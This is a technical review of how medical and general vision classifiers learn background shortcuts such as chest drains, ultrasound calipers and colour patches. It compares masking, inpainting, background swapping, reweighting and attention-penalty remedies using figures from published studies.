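# Inpainting, masking and reweighting as remedies for background shortcuts in vision models

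## Background shortcuts and the four responses to them

A vision model learns to label images from examples, and it will use anything in them that predicts the label. That can include features that should not affect the label, such as the pen marks a doctor drew around a mole, or a marker that one hospital's X-ray machine prints in the corner. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, and it is a background shortcut if it lies outside the part of the image that should determine the label. Shortcuts cause errors when the model is used in a setting where the feature no longer predicts the label.

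The best-known medical case is the chest drain. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. A common treatment is to insert a tube, the drain, which lets the air out and shows up on later X-rays. Because the drain is inserted after the diagnosis, a model that has learned to find drains will appear to detect collapsed lungs very well but will do poorly on patients who haven't been treated yet.

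Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist on the team reviewed the errors of a public model for NIH-CXR14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) it missed had no drain. Such models are usually scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on the cases with a drain and 0.77 on the cases without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected the easy cases. Those cases also mattered least because they had already been treated, and a treated pneumothorax is usually benign, while an untreated one can kill.

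Data from a Munich hospital count against the explanation that drained pneumothoraces are easier to detect because doctors drain the larger ones. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) recorded the width of the air gap and the presence of tubes. About 40% of one-sided pneumothoraces had a gap under 1 cm, whether or not there was a tube, yet one of the team's algorithms scored an AUC of 0.601 without tubes and 0.767 with them. A later version was trained with the pneumothorax outlined in every positive image, and the difference was smaller, with an AUC of 0.831 without tubes and 0.892 with them. However, its training images also came partly from other hospitals, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

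The measured effect of the shortcut depends a lot on which images are compared. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained on a different collection, CheXpert, and got an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. But none of their negative images contained a drain, so the model had no chance to mistake a drain for the disease. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, ran a harsher test. In their training set, 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases had none, so a model that only looked for drains would be right 75% of the time. A standard network reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern. On images that broke it (pneumothorax without a drain, and drains without pneumothorax), the AUC was 0.23, so the network ranked the wrong patient higher about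 77% of the time. The test set had only 100 images, but an AUC that far below 0.5 is hard to attribute to chance.

Newer kinds of model still show the effect. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that learn from X-rays together with their written reports, and five did better on images with drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) trained a new classifier on the image features of one of these models, MedCLIP, and found only a small difference, 0.840 against 0.812. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the drain labels for the negative images came from an automatic detector. The detector reported a drain in 46% of the X-rays without a pneumothorax, whereas the Munich annotators found tubes in 13% of theirs, and it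 also missed some obvious drains. Such errors tend to make two groups look more alike than they are.

### Regions, masks and groups

The *region of interest* (ROI) is the part of an image that experts believe contains the evidence for the label, such as the lungs in a chest X-ray or the optic disc in an eye photograph used to check for glaucoma. Everything else is *background*. This division is crude. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) takes the lungs as the ROI for five chest conditions, but one is an enlarged heart and another is fluid around the lungs, which can show outside the lung outline. A shortcut can also lie within the ROI. The inner end of the chest drain is inside the chest, so part of the tube usually overlaps the lung on the X-ray, and blanking everything outside the lungs would leave that part visible.

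A *mask* is a map that marks each pixel as inside or outside the ROI. It can follow the outline exactly or leave a margin. *Mask of truth* uses both an exact lung outline and a box around it, since the box hides the shape of the lungs and includes neighbouring organs such as the heart. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) compares lung masks with margins of 15 and 50 pixels. The tighter mask lowered the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and the looser one recovered part of the loss, so the effect of masking depends on the mask used.

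A *group* is all the examples that share one label and one background type. Chest X-rays with or without a pneumothorax, and with or without a drain, form four groups. The standard example with everyday photographs is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting pictures of birds onto pictures of land or water. Most of the waterbirds are on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. These 56 are *counterexamples*, images in which the label and background don't have their usual pairing. An X-ray of a collapsed lung taken before a drain is inserted is also a counterexample.

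Average accuracy is a poor measure of how a model does on counterexamples, because a model could get all 56 of those waterbirds wrong and still be right on almost 99% of the training images. On new images, a standard network in this study had an average accuracy of 97.3% but a *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it did worst, of only 60.0%. Recent work on the same benchmark, such as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), still reports both.

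### One formula for every edit

Anyone who wants to take the background out of play by changing pixels is doing some version of this:

edited image = m·x + (1 − m)·f

The masked image is m·x + (1 − m)·f, computed pixel by pixel, where x is the original image, m is the mask (1 inside the region of interest, 0 outside) and f is the fill. For example, if the region of interest is the lungs and the fill is black (brightness 0), a pixel with brightness 180 stays at 1·180 + 0·0 = 180 inside the lungs and becomes 0·180 + 1·0 = 0 outside them. Swapping m and 1 − m hides the lungs and keeps the surroundings. The formula is from *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018), which used it to find which parts of an image a classifier depends on.

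The methods differ in f. If f is a constant (such as black or an average colour), random noise or shuffled pixels, the edit is *masking*. If f is content that a program has generated to fit the rest of the picture, the edit is *inpainting*. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) gives the usual definition of inpainting as recovering missing pixels so that they look plausible beside what remains. Inpainting doesn't require a neural network. *Combining Bayesian and Deep Learning Methods for the Delineation of the Fan* (2021) replaces unwanted annotations on ultrasound images with a weighted sum of the neighbouring pixels, starting from the edge of the gap.

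If f comes from another photograph, the edit is *background swapping*. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with nine broad classes of everyday images, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. They removed the object from each donor photograph by tiling a piece of its background over it, then pasted each foreground object onto a background from its own class, a random class or the next class on the list. Only the random choice cuts the link between background and label. A background from the same class preserves the link, and one from the next class replaces it with an equally regular link in which the background always comes from the wrong class. Realistic pixels therefore don't guarantee that a shortcut is gone, because it also matters which background goes with which label.

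*Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) distinguishes early masking from late masking. Early masking blanks the background in the input image. Late masking lets the network process the whole image for a few layers, then blanks the parts of its internal representation that correspond to the background.

Papers use the word "inpainting" inconsistently. Chang and colleagues call every fill an "in-fill", whether it is plain grey or produced by a generative model. *HistoLens* (Sandeep, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) uses "ROI In-painting" for a uniform fill in the average colour of the tissue. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) reserves "inpainter" for generative models and contrasts them with greying out, blurring and noise, which often produce unrealistic images. The narrower sense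 is more useful, so in this report "inpainting" means filling a region with plausible content from a generative or interpolation method. A fill in one uniform colour is a *flat fill*, which this report treats as a kind of masking even when the original paper calls it inpainting.

### Three moments to intervene

The same edit can do three quite different jobs, depending on when it happens.

Editing the training images changes what the model can learn, because it can't learn to rely on a chest drain that isn't in the picture. Another option is to leave the finished model as it is and edit each new image before it goes into the model. A hospital might, for instance, run a program that outlines the lungs on every incoming X-ray and blanks the rest. That requires a good mask for every patient, and unless the model also trained on blanked images, its inputs will be unlike its training data. A third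 option is to edit images only to test a finished model. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses objects on plain black, plain white or noise backgrounds only as controls, to isolate how much recognition comes from the object.

*Mask of truth* shows why these need to be kept apart. Sourget and colleagues made five versions of a chest X-ray collection: full images, images without the lungs, images with only the lungs, and the last two again with a box instead of the exact outline. They trained a model on each version and tested every model on all five. For fluid around the lungs, every model, including the one trained only on lungs, had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93 on the kind of image it was trained on. But the full-image model scored close to chance or below it on lung-only images cut to the exact outline. Those images did contain enough information to detect the fluid, either in the tissue or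 in the outline of the mask. The full-image model may not have learned to use that information, or it may have failed because its training images had no such black surroundings, and we can't tell which from the score.

### Four responses

Reweighting acts during training but leaves the input x unchanged. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, and reweighting makes some examples count for more in that average. To give the four Waterbirds groups equal total weight, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would have to count about 21 times as much as an average image. Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO (for "distributionally robust optimization") instead minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest error.

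That makes four things one can do about a suspicious background:

- Mask it, so that a constant or noise takes the place of whatever was there.
- Inpaint or swap it, so that the image still looks like an image but its background no longer goes with the label.
- Reweight the examples, so that the counterexamples already in the data count for more.
- Keep it, on the grounds that some of it is real evidence and the model may be right to use it.

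This list is not complete. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) review many methods that work on the model's internal representation. They got their best results by repeating examples from the rare groups while also forcing the network to store the disease and the confounding feature separately. Instead of retraining their network, which relied on drains, Kina and Petersen rescaled its scores separately for images with and without a drain. The AUC of 0.23 rose to 0.73, while the AUC of 0.995 fell to the same 0.73. The network must have learned real signs of pneumothorax but given more weight to the drain. This method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

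The four responses differ largely in what one has to know in advance. Editing the background requires an outline of the ROI in each image, but the person drawing it doesn't need to know what the shortcut is. Reweighting by group requires no outlines, but somebody has to suspect drains and then label them. Labelling may be the easier step. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two people with no medical background labelled drains in about 3,500 X-rays, and a detector trained on their labels reached an AUC of about 0.90 against a radiologist's labels. A radiologist had to read through a model's mistakes before anyone suspected the drains.

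Blanking out the background leaves the outline of the mask visible, and if sick and healthy organs have different outlines, the model may learn to use the outline as a new shortcut. Inpainting hides the outline, but the program that fills in the background does so by looking at the region of interest, which contains the disease, so the new background may carry signs of it. People also disagree about what a removal test (hiding a region and seeing how the predictions change) proves about a model that never trained on images with missing regions. Some datasets have no counterexamples at all, such as one where every patient with a collapsed lung has a drain and nobody else does. Reweighting can't help there because there are no counterexamples to give more weight to. Editing can create the missing images, provided the edits don't reveal the label.

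## The case for masking the background

Masking removes the background pixels from the input, so a model can't learn from them. If everything outside the lungs is black in every X-ray, a hospital's marker in the corner can't affect the diagnosis, even if nobody had noticed it. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) makes this case for chest X-rays, arguing that a network given the whole image may learn something other than pneumonia and still score well. The journal version lists likely sources of such shortcuts, such as notes printed into the image about the machine, operator, hospital or patient. Brain-imaging researchers similarly strip the skull from scans, and some skin-cancer models take only the lesion as input.

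Masking also requires less than inpainting or reweighting. It doesn't need group labels or a generative model, which could add false tissue to a medical image. A doctor can also see what was removed from a masked X-ray, whereas it is harder to see what a set of training weights changed.

The best evidence that masking works comes from photographs of birds. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* trained networks to identify 200 species from ordinary photographs, then tested them on the same species pasted onto new backgrounds. Blanking the background in both training and testing raised accuracy from 66% to 80% for one convolutional network and from 77% to 87% for a vision transformer. Results outside such benchmarks are less clear. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) trained on one collection of leaf photographs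 and tested on another, and masking raised the F1 score by an average of 0.066 over 36 comparisons (p = 0.06). The benefit varied a lot depending on which collection was used for training.

### Where the mask comes from

Drawing outlines by hand is slow, so most projects draw a few and train a network to do the rest. *Predicting Mechanical Ventilation and Mortality in COVID-19 Using Radiomics and Deep Learning* outlined the lungs in 100 X-rays, as well as objects such as pacemakers and ECG leads. It then trained one network to find lungs and another to find objects, ran both on the remaining 611 X-rays, reviewed every mask and corrected the bad ones. Many projects can skip most of this work. *CheXmask* offers ready-made masks for large chest X-ray collections, with an automatic quality estimate for each, although human review was limited to one physician checking a sample. Another option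 is a general segmentation model such as MedSAM, which outlines whatever lies inside a box the user draws.

A mask can come from a network that was never trained to outline objects. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and gives each patch a weight, called attention, when it summarises the image. In models trained without labels (self-supervised models), the attention tends to fall on the main object. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) found in *A²* that small models focus on the object better than large ones. In one family, a model with 21 million parameters put 76.7% of its attention inside the box around the bird in Waterbirds images, compared with 57.7% for a model 320 times larger.

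Rammohan and colleagues used a small model to choose two square crops from each image and a large model to extract features from them for a simple classifier. Compared with running the large model on full images, this raised worst-group accuracy from 92.8% to 95.3% on Waterbirds and from 52.4% to 64.6% on a harder benchmark. But on a set of eight animals photographed in unfamiliar settings, accuracy on the worst class fell from 75.9% to 70.8%. Chest X-rays also lack the single obvious object that animal photographs usually have, and a bright drain might well attract more attention than the faint edge of a collapsed lung.

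*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) tests learned masks on X-rays of collapsed lungs. Its system learns from the diagnosis labels alone to divide each image into eight parts plus background, then classifies using only the eight parts. Its AUC on the worst group was 0.659. A comparable system that masked late, after the network had processed the whole image, scored 0.481, which is no better than guessing. Late masking fails because each deep feature draws on a wide area of the image, so a feature located over the lung can already contain information about a tube beside it.

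One of the eight parts covered the centre of the chest, where drains are common and collapsed lungs rarely show. Dropping that part, along with patches that fitted their assigned part poorly, raised the worst-group AUC to 0.690, close to the 0.720 that the team got with hand-drawn boxes. This supports the claim that masks are easy to inspect, but it also shows that a system that learns its region from the labels can select the shortcut.

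### The margin, the fill and the need for a mask at use

Whoever makes the mask has to choose how much margin to leave around the object. A tighter margin removes more potential shortcuts, but it is more likely to cut off relevant evidence if the outline is slightly wrong or the evidence extends past it.

Masking usually fills the background with black, but a vision transformer can do without a fill. It computes an attention score for each pair of patches, and Aniraj and colleagues add minus infinity to the score of any pair that includes a background patch. The network then converts scores to weights by taking exponentials. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the background patches contribute nothing.

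A model trained on masked images usually needs masked images when it is used, too. *Masking Strategies* tested every combination of masked and unmasked images in training and testing. The convolutional network trained on masked birds scored 80.1% on masked test images but only 67.2% on the same images with their backgrounds, barely above the 66.0% of a network trained without masking. The transformer's accuracy fell less, from 86.9% to 82.2%, compared with 76.7% without any masking. Training on masked images doesn't teach a network to ignore backgrounds, because those images don't contain any.

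*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses a different method because making a mask for every new patient takes extra computing and adds a step that can go wrong.

Segmentation errors are dangerous because disease causes them, and any diseased tissue left outside the mask is lost to the classifier. A healthy lung is dark on an X-ray, so its edge is easy to find. Severe pneumonia turns parts of the lung white, like the tissue around it. *Deep Learning-based Four-region Lung Segmentation in Chest Radiography for COVID-19 Diagnosis* (2020) describes how dense patches at the base of the lungs hid the boundary, so the software drew the lungs too small. The same thing happens in CT scans. In *Comparative study of deep learning methods for the automatic segmentation of lung* (2020), the automatic lung masks included only 68.5% to 84.5% of the consolidation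 (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

### What a tight lung mask costs

In the MedSAM study mentioned earlier, Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) tuned MedSAM on 292 X-rays with lung outlines that radiologists had checked, then used it to mask 10,486 images from NIH-CXR14. They shrank each mask by 5 pixels to remove specks, then grew it by 15 pixels (tight) or 50 pixels (loose), so even the tight mask left a thin rim around the lungs. They trained two standard networks to recognise five findings on full, tightly masked and loosely masked images. They repeated this on five random splits of the data. The table gives the average AUC for each finding, with the F1 score in the last row.

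| | ResNet50, full | ResNet50, tight | ResNet50, loose | DenseNet121, full | DenseNet121, tight | DenseNet121, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.811 |
| Nodule | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.721 |
| Pneumonia | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.709 | 0.706 | 0.682 | 0.698 |
| Oedema | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.902 | 0.900 |
| Fibrosis | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.782 |
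| All five, AUC | 0.794 | 0.786 | 0.792 | 0.783 | 0.777 | 0.782 |
| All five, F1 | 0.539 | 0.508 | 0.527 | 0.517 | 0.506 | 0.521 |

The tight mask made both networks worse at detecting pneumonia and oedema (fluid in the lungs), but only ResNet50 worse at detecting fibrosis (scarring). It made almost no difference to the detection of masses and nodules, which are compact spots. Miao and colleagues suspect that it cut away useful tissue near the roots of the lungs and along their edges. The loose mask recovered most of the average loss in performance. It also made ResNet50 better at separating normal X-rays from abnormal ones (0.791 against 0.772), but DenseNet121 got slightly worse at this, so the gain may not come from masking itself.

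These losses are small, and the study was unlikely to find a benefit because its training and test images came from the same collection. A marker that predicted disease in the training images would also predict it in the test images, so hiding it would tend to lower the score. Miao and colleagues also split the data by image, so the same patient could appear in both sets. That may have helped the full images most, since they contain more detail that a model could use to recognise a patient. Even if masking had removed a real shortcut, the score would probably have dropped slightly. A fairer test would use X-rays from another hospital.

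### Masking the shortcut itself

In fetal ultrasound, as with the inner end of a chest drain, the shortcut lies on top of the anatomy, so the mask has to cover the shortcut itself. Sonographers measuring a fetus add text and small crosses called calipers to the image, and both differ between a head, an abdomen and a thigh bone. Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, trained networks to recognise these views. On raw images, a network got 97.0% of marked test images right but only 85.6% of unmarked ones. This gap is a problem if the software is meant to help during the scan, before anyone has placed a caliper.

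The caliper marks on the ultrasound images were yellow, so a simple colour filter could find them. Covering them with black boxes raised accuracy on unmarked images to 91.7%, and replacing them with noise raised it to 92.9%. Four methods that filled in plausible texture, from simple interpolation to a generative network, reached 92.7% to 93.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from simply hiding the marks, even though a black box still shows where a mark was. The remaining gap may be partly due to image quality, since sonographers tend to mark their better images.

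The edits didn't help on scans from another country, which had no marks. Accuracy was 80.5% without the edits and between 79.2% and 80.8% with them. Mikolaj and colleagues also tried a training set in which 23% of the images were originally unmarked. The network trained on these raw images scored 84.7% on the foreign scans, and black boxes lowered that to 80.9%. Results varied by around three points between runs, but including unmarked images seems to have helped more on the foreign scans than any of the edits did.

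Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, then found the same shortcut in networks that outline organs. They used videos in which the sonographer freezes the picture and adds the marks. The anatomy doesn't change, so the outline shouldn't either. But for the cervix, the outlines from before and after the marks were added had an average overlap score (Dice) of only 82.4 out of 100. After training on images without marks, the score was 97.0. This complicates masking in general, because most masks come from segmentation networks, which can evidently have shortcuts too.

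Lin and colleagues noted that removing calipers was not yet standard practice. By late 2025, several fetal ultrasound projects were routinely removing them when preparing images, usually with simple inpainting instead of black boxes. *Deep Learning Analysis of Prenatal Ultrasound for Identification of Ventriculomegaly* (2025) and *Improved cystic hygroma detection from prenatal imaging using ultrasound-specific self-supervised representation learning* (2025) both fill the gaps by spreading the surrounding pixel values inward. *Self-Supervised Ultrasound Representation Learning for Renal Anomaly Prediction in Prenatal Imaging* (2025) also reports a manual check of every cleaned image.

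### Penalising attention outside the region

A softer version of masking shows the network the whole image but adds a penalty to the training loss when the network relies on the background:

loss = classification error + λ · reliance on the background

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The mask is needed only during training, so nobody has to segment each new patient's image. But the penalty doesn't guarantee that the background has no effect on the prediction, because the network still receives the background as input and may still use it a little.

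One way to measure reliance is to ask how much the prediction would change if a pixel changed slightly. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, use a penalty of this kind that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017:

penalty = Σᵢ (Aᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log ŷₖ)²

Here xᵢ is a pixel, ŷₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and Aᵢ is 1 if the pixel is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The method for getting A is new. An expert writes a short description of each class, such as what an arthritic knee looks like. The software then picks the training images with the most confident predictions, since shortcuts tend to produce these, and divides each image into regions that influenced the prediction. A large vision-language model uses the description to identify which regions are irrelevant.

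They tried this on knee X-rays in which half of the healthy knees and only 2.5% of the arthritic ones had a hospital tag at the edge. Worst-group accuracy rose by 0.16 with GPT-4o as the judge and by 0.20 with GPT-5, without a loss in overall accuracy. A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, was right about only 42% of the regions it flagged and still produced a gain of 0.09. In a user study, 18 data scientists familiar with medical images agreed with the choice of irrelevant regions 88% of the time, but spotting a tag beside a knee requires no medical training. Asking radiologists about a case where the relevant tissue is in dispute would be more informative.

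Yang (2026), in *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, describes a method called Right for the Right Regions. It compares two heat maps of each training image. The teacher map T comes from vision-language software that is told what to look for, such as "bird". The student map S shows which places contributed most to the classifier's score for the correct label. Yang scales both maps so that they sum to 1 and penalises the difference:

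loss = classification error + λ · KL(T ‖ S)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the maps match and grows as the student gives less weight to places that are important in the teacher's map. The network first learns to classify without the penalty. On a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples in training, worst-group accuracy was 84.8% with the delayed penalty, 63.4% with the penalty on from the start, and 40.3% for an ordinary network. When 5% of the training images were counterexamples, the method reached 87.1% and a reweighting method reached 90.4%, but the reweighting method scored only 38.4% when there were none.

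The result without counterexamples is the most impressive in this line of work, but Yang chose the settings over 50 trials using a validation set with equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background. Someone with no counterexamples couldn't tune the method this way. Yang also found that blurring or inverting 15% of the teacher maps barely changed the result. However, those errors were limited to a fixed subset of otherwise good maps, and a segmentation program that always misses the densest pneumonia makes a different kind of error.

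It's less clear that better attention leads to better predictions. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) used real segmentation masks and a penalty of β − α, where α is the average attention inside the region and β the average outside. On breast ultrasound, attention overlapped with the tumour by 34% to 43%, depending on the network, against 2% to 3% for a rival method that got its regions from a vision-language model, but the two methods had similar accuracy. Both usually beat ordinary training, with CAMAL's gains ranging from under one point to about twelve. The test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so a network that used the background would have lost little accuracy by doing so. Viviano and colleagues more directly examined the link between attention maps and performance on data from elsewhere.

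### What masking assumes

Both hard and soft masking assume that somebody knows where the evidence is in the image. Koebler and colleagues concede that experts often learn to recognise a disease by intuition and struggle to describe it, and that real and misleading features sometimes appear in the same place.

The region must also be complete. Standard lung masks on X-rays leave out the parts of the lungs behind other structures, such as the heart. According to *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks* (2024), which compared masks with CT scans, these parts make up about a quarter of the lung volume, and there are no agreed rules for drawing the masks. A larger region leaves out less. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a chest region based on automatic masks contained, on average, 96% to 99% of the area of findings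 marked by radiologists at three sites. At the worst site, however, one finding in twenty had at least 23% of its area outside the region. Some of that area may have been healthy tissue, because the radiologists there marked findings with boxes, whose corners extend past the finding.

Finally, the mask has to be correct, and agreement between masks is weak evidence of that. The same study found almost perfect overlap between its masks and those of *CheXmask*, but both sets came from the same segmentation network and would share its mistakes.

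*Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) shows how hard it can be to interpret a drop in accuracy. Its penalty on attention outside the lung mask lowered accuracy most for opacities, fluid around the lungs, consolidation and masses, which are the findings most likely to spoil the lung segmentation. Faulty masks may have caused the network to be penalised for using the disease itself. But it's also possible that the network without the penalty scored higher by relying on shortcuts outside the lungs.

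## The case for inpainting or swapping the background

Unlike masking, inpainting and swapping keep the training images similar to those the network is used on after training, so nobody has to outline the lungs or the mole in each new patient's image.

Inpainting and swapping also let the same object appear against different backgrounds. If the same mole appears in training with a ruler, without a ruler and on several kinds of skin, always with the same label, the surroundings carry no information about the label. Using them then does not improve the network's predictions. This only works if the background is chosen independently of the label, as in the random swaps that Xiao and colleagues made.

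An edit can target three different parts of the image:

- **The known artefact**, such as a ruler. The label stays the same and most of the image is untouched, but somebody has to know about the artefact and find it in every image.
- **Everything outside the region of interest.** The label stays the same, and the edit also removes shortcuts that nobody has noticed, but most of the image may become synthetic.
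- **The region of interest itself.** Painting healthy tissue over a tumour changes the label from diseased to healthy. The background doesn't change, so the same background now appears with both labels.

### How a diffusion model fills a gap

Most recent work on medical images uses diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it step by step. Mangussi, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting*, set out the mathematics. Training starts with a real image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

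x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here t is the number of noising steps, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. When ᾱ_t is 0.81, the result is 0.9 times the original plus 0.44 times the noise. When ᾱ_t is 0.01, the original is multiplied by only 0.1, and the result is almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy image and t, and learns to estimate the noise.

To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise and works backwards. At each step the network makes an estimate ε̂ of the noise in the current image, and the program removes part of it:

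x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) + a little fresh noise

The α_t in this formula belongs to a single step, and ᾱ_t is the product of all the α values up to that step.

This produces an entirely new image, whereas inpainting has to keep part of an old one. A widely used method called RePaint puts the known pixels back at every step. Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, write it as

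x_{t−1} = M · x_{t−1}^known + (1 − M) · x̂_{t−1}

where M is 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels to fill. Each round works like this:

1. The network removes one step's worth of noise from the whole image, giving x̂_{t−1}.
2. The program takes the original image and adds as much noise as an image should have at step t − 1, giving x_{t−1}^known.
3. It keeps the known pixels from the second image and the gap from the first, then starts the next round.

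This applies the general editing formula at every step instead of once. The known pixels need added noise because the network was trained on images with the same noise level throughout. The network processes the known pixels and the gap together, so the fill can match its surroundings. For example, a rib that enters the gap on one side can continue on the other. By the last step no noise is left, and the known pixels are the original ones.

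Many models, including Stable Diffusion, inpaint a compressed version of the image to save computing time. Compression can slightly alter pixels that should stay the same, so some pipelines paste the original object back in afterwards. Some models also accept a text prompt that guides what they generate.

The medical literature on these methods is growing quickly, but little of it concerns shortcuts. Of the 60 studies that Mangussi and colleagues reviewed, 18 remove artefacts (such as the distortions that metal implants cause in CT scans), 16 create extra training images, and 12 replace diseased tissue with healthy tissue. Shortcut removal isn't one of the survey's categories. The most common quality measures compare the filled pixels with the original ones, so they don't test whether a classifier could still find a trace of the drain.

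The survey also includes a test of ten models. On brain scans, one model scored 42 decibels on a standard measure of accuracy when random pixels were missing, but only 21 when the brightest pixels were missing. The best model fell from 45 to 40. Drains, pacemakers and printed markers are often among the brightest things on an X-ray, so a model's score on random gaps may poorly predict how well it would remove these objects.

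### Painting out a known artefact

In a simple early example, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, 2021) used 21,804 images from ISIC, a public archive of skin lesion images. About 46% of the benign images included a coloured patch for calibrating colours, and none of the malignant ones did, so a network could learn that a patch means no cancer.

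Nauta and colleagues trained one network on the original images and a second on copies in which they had painted skin over the patches. For the inpainting, they used an older kind of network than a diffusion model. It had first been trained to fill gaps in pictures of celebrities' faces, and they trained it further on skin without patches. They also enlarged each mask slightly, because a leftover rim of colour might have led the inpainting network to paint the patch back in.

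They tested both networks on benign images with the patches removed and on malignant images with patches pasted in. The table shows the share of images each network classified correctly.

| Test images | Trained on originals | Trained with patches painted out |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch painted out | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, unaltered | 88.6% | 83.9% |
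| Malignant, patch pasted in | 19.1% | 51.2% |

The first network missed about four in five cancers when a patch was beside them. Retraining helped a lot, but a patch still lowered the detection rate from 83.9% to 51.2%, even though the second network had never seen one in training. Painting skin over the same spots had little effect, so the patches weren't hiding anything important. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the second network reacted unpredictably because the patches were unlike anything in its training data.

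Masking has the same weakness. The argument from variety suggests pasting patches into some of the malignant training images instead, so that patches appear with both labels. Nauta and colleagues made such images, but only for testing.

They also warn that the painted areas might become a new shortcut, since only benign training images had them, though they found little evidence of this. When they painted over random areas of images without patches, the first network's detection rate for cancer fell from 90.2% to 87.0%, and the retrained network's fell from 86.8% to 79.3%. This is a little less reassuring than their conclusion, because we would expect a larger drop if the retrained network had begun to associate painted skin with benign moles. They propose painting over random areas in other training images too if the problem arises.

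A coloured patch is easy to outline, but a pacemaker or a drain isn't. In 2024, Weng, Pegios and colleagues, in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, introduced FastDiME, which finds the area to edit by itself. It uses a classifier that has learned to recognise, say, pacemakers, and steers the denoising towards an image in which this classifier no longer finds one. At each step it estimates what the finished image will look like by solving the noising formula for x₀:

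estimated image = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

The program compares this estimate with the original. Pixels that differ a lot form the mask, and the rest return to their original values. The early estimates are blurry, so the program starts using the mask only about halfway through. An earlier method ran a complete generation process at every step to get a clean image. Using the quick estimate instead cut the time for 1,000 face images from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

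Weng and colleagues used the edited images to test classifiers. For each of three shortcuts, they made training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images contained it, compared with 0%, 25% or 50% of the healthy ones. In the 50% set, the shortcut did not help predict disease. They then added or removed the shortcut in test images and measured the average change in the classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1.

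| Shortcut and diagnosis | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler, malignant skin lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The change grows with the bias, as it should. But editing a pacemaker still moved the balanced classifier's score by 0.12, even though that classifier had no reason to use pacemakers, so some of the change probably comes from side effects of the edit. Without that comparison, a result of 0.15 would be hard to interpret.

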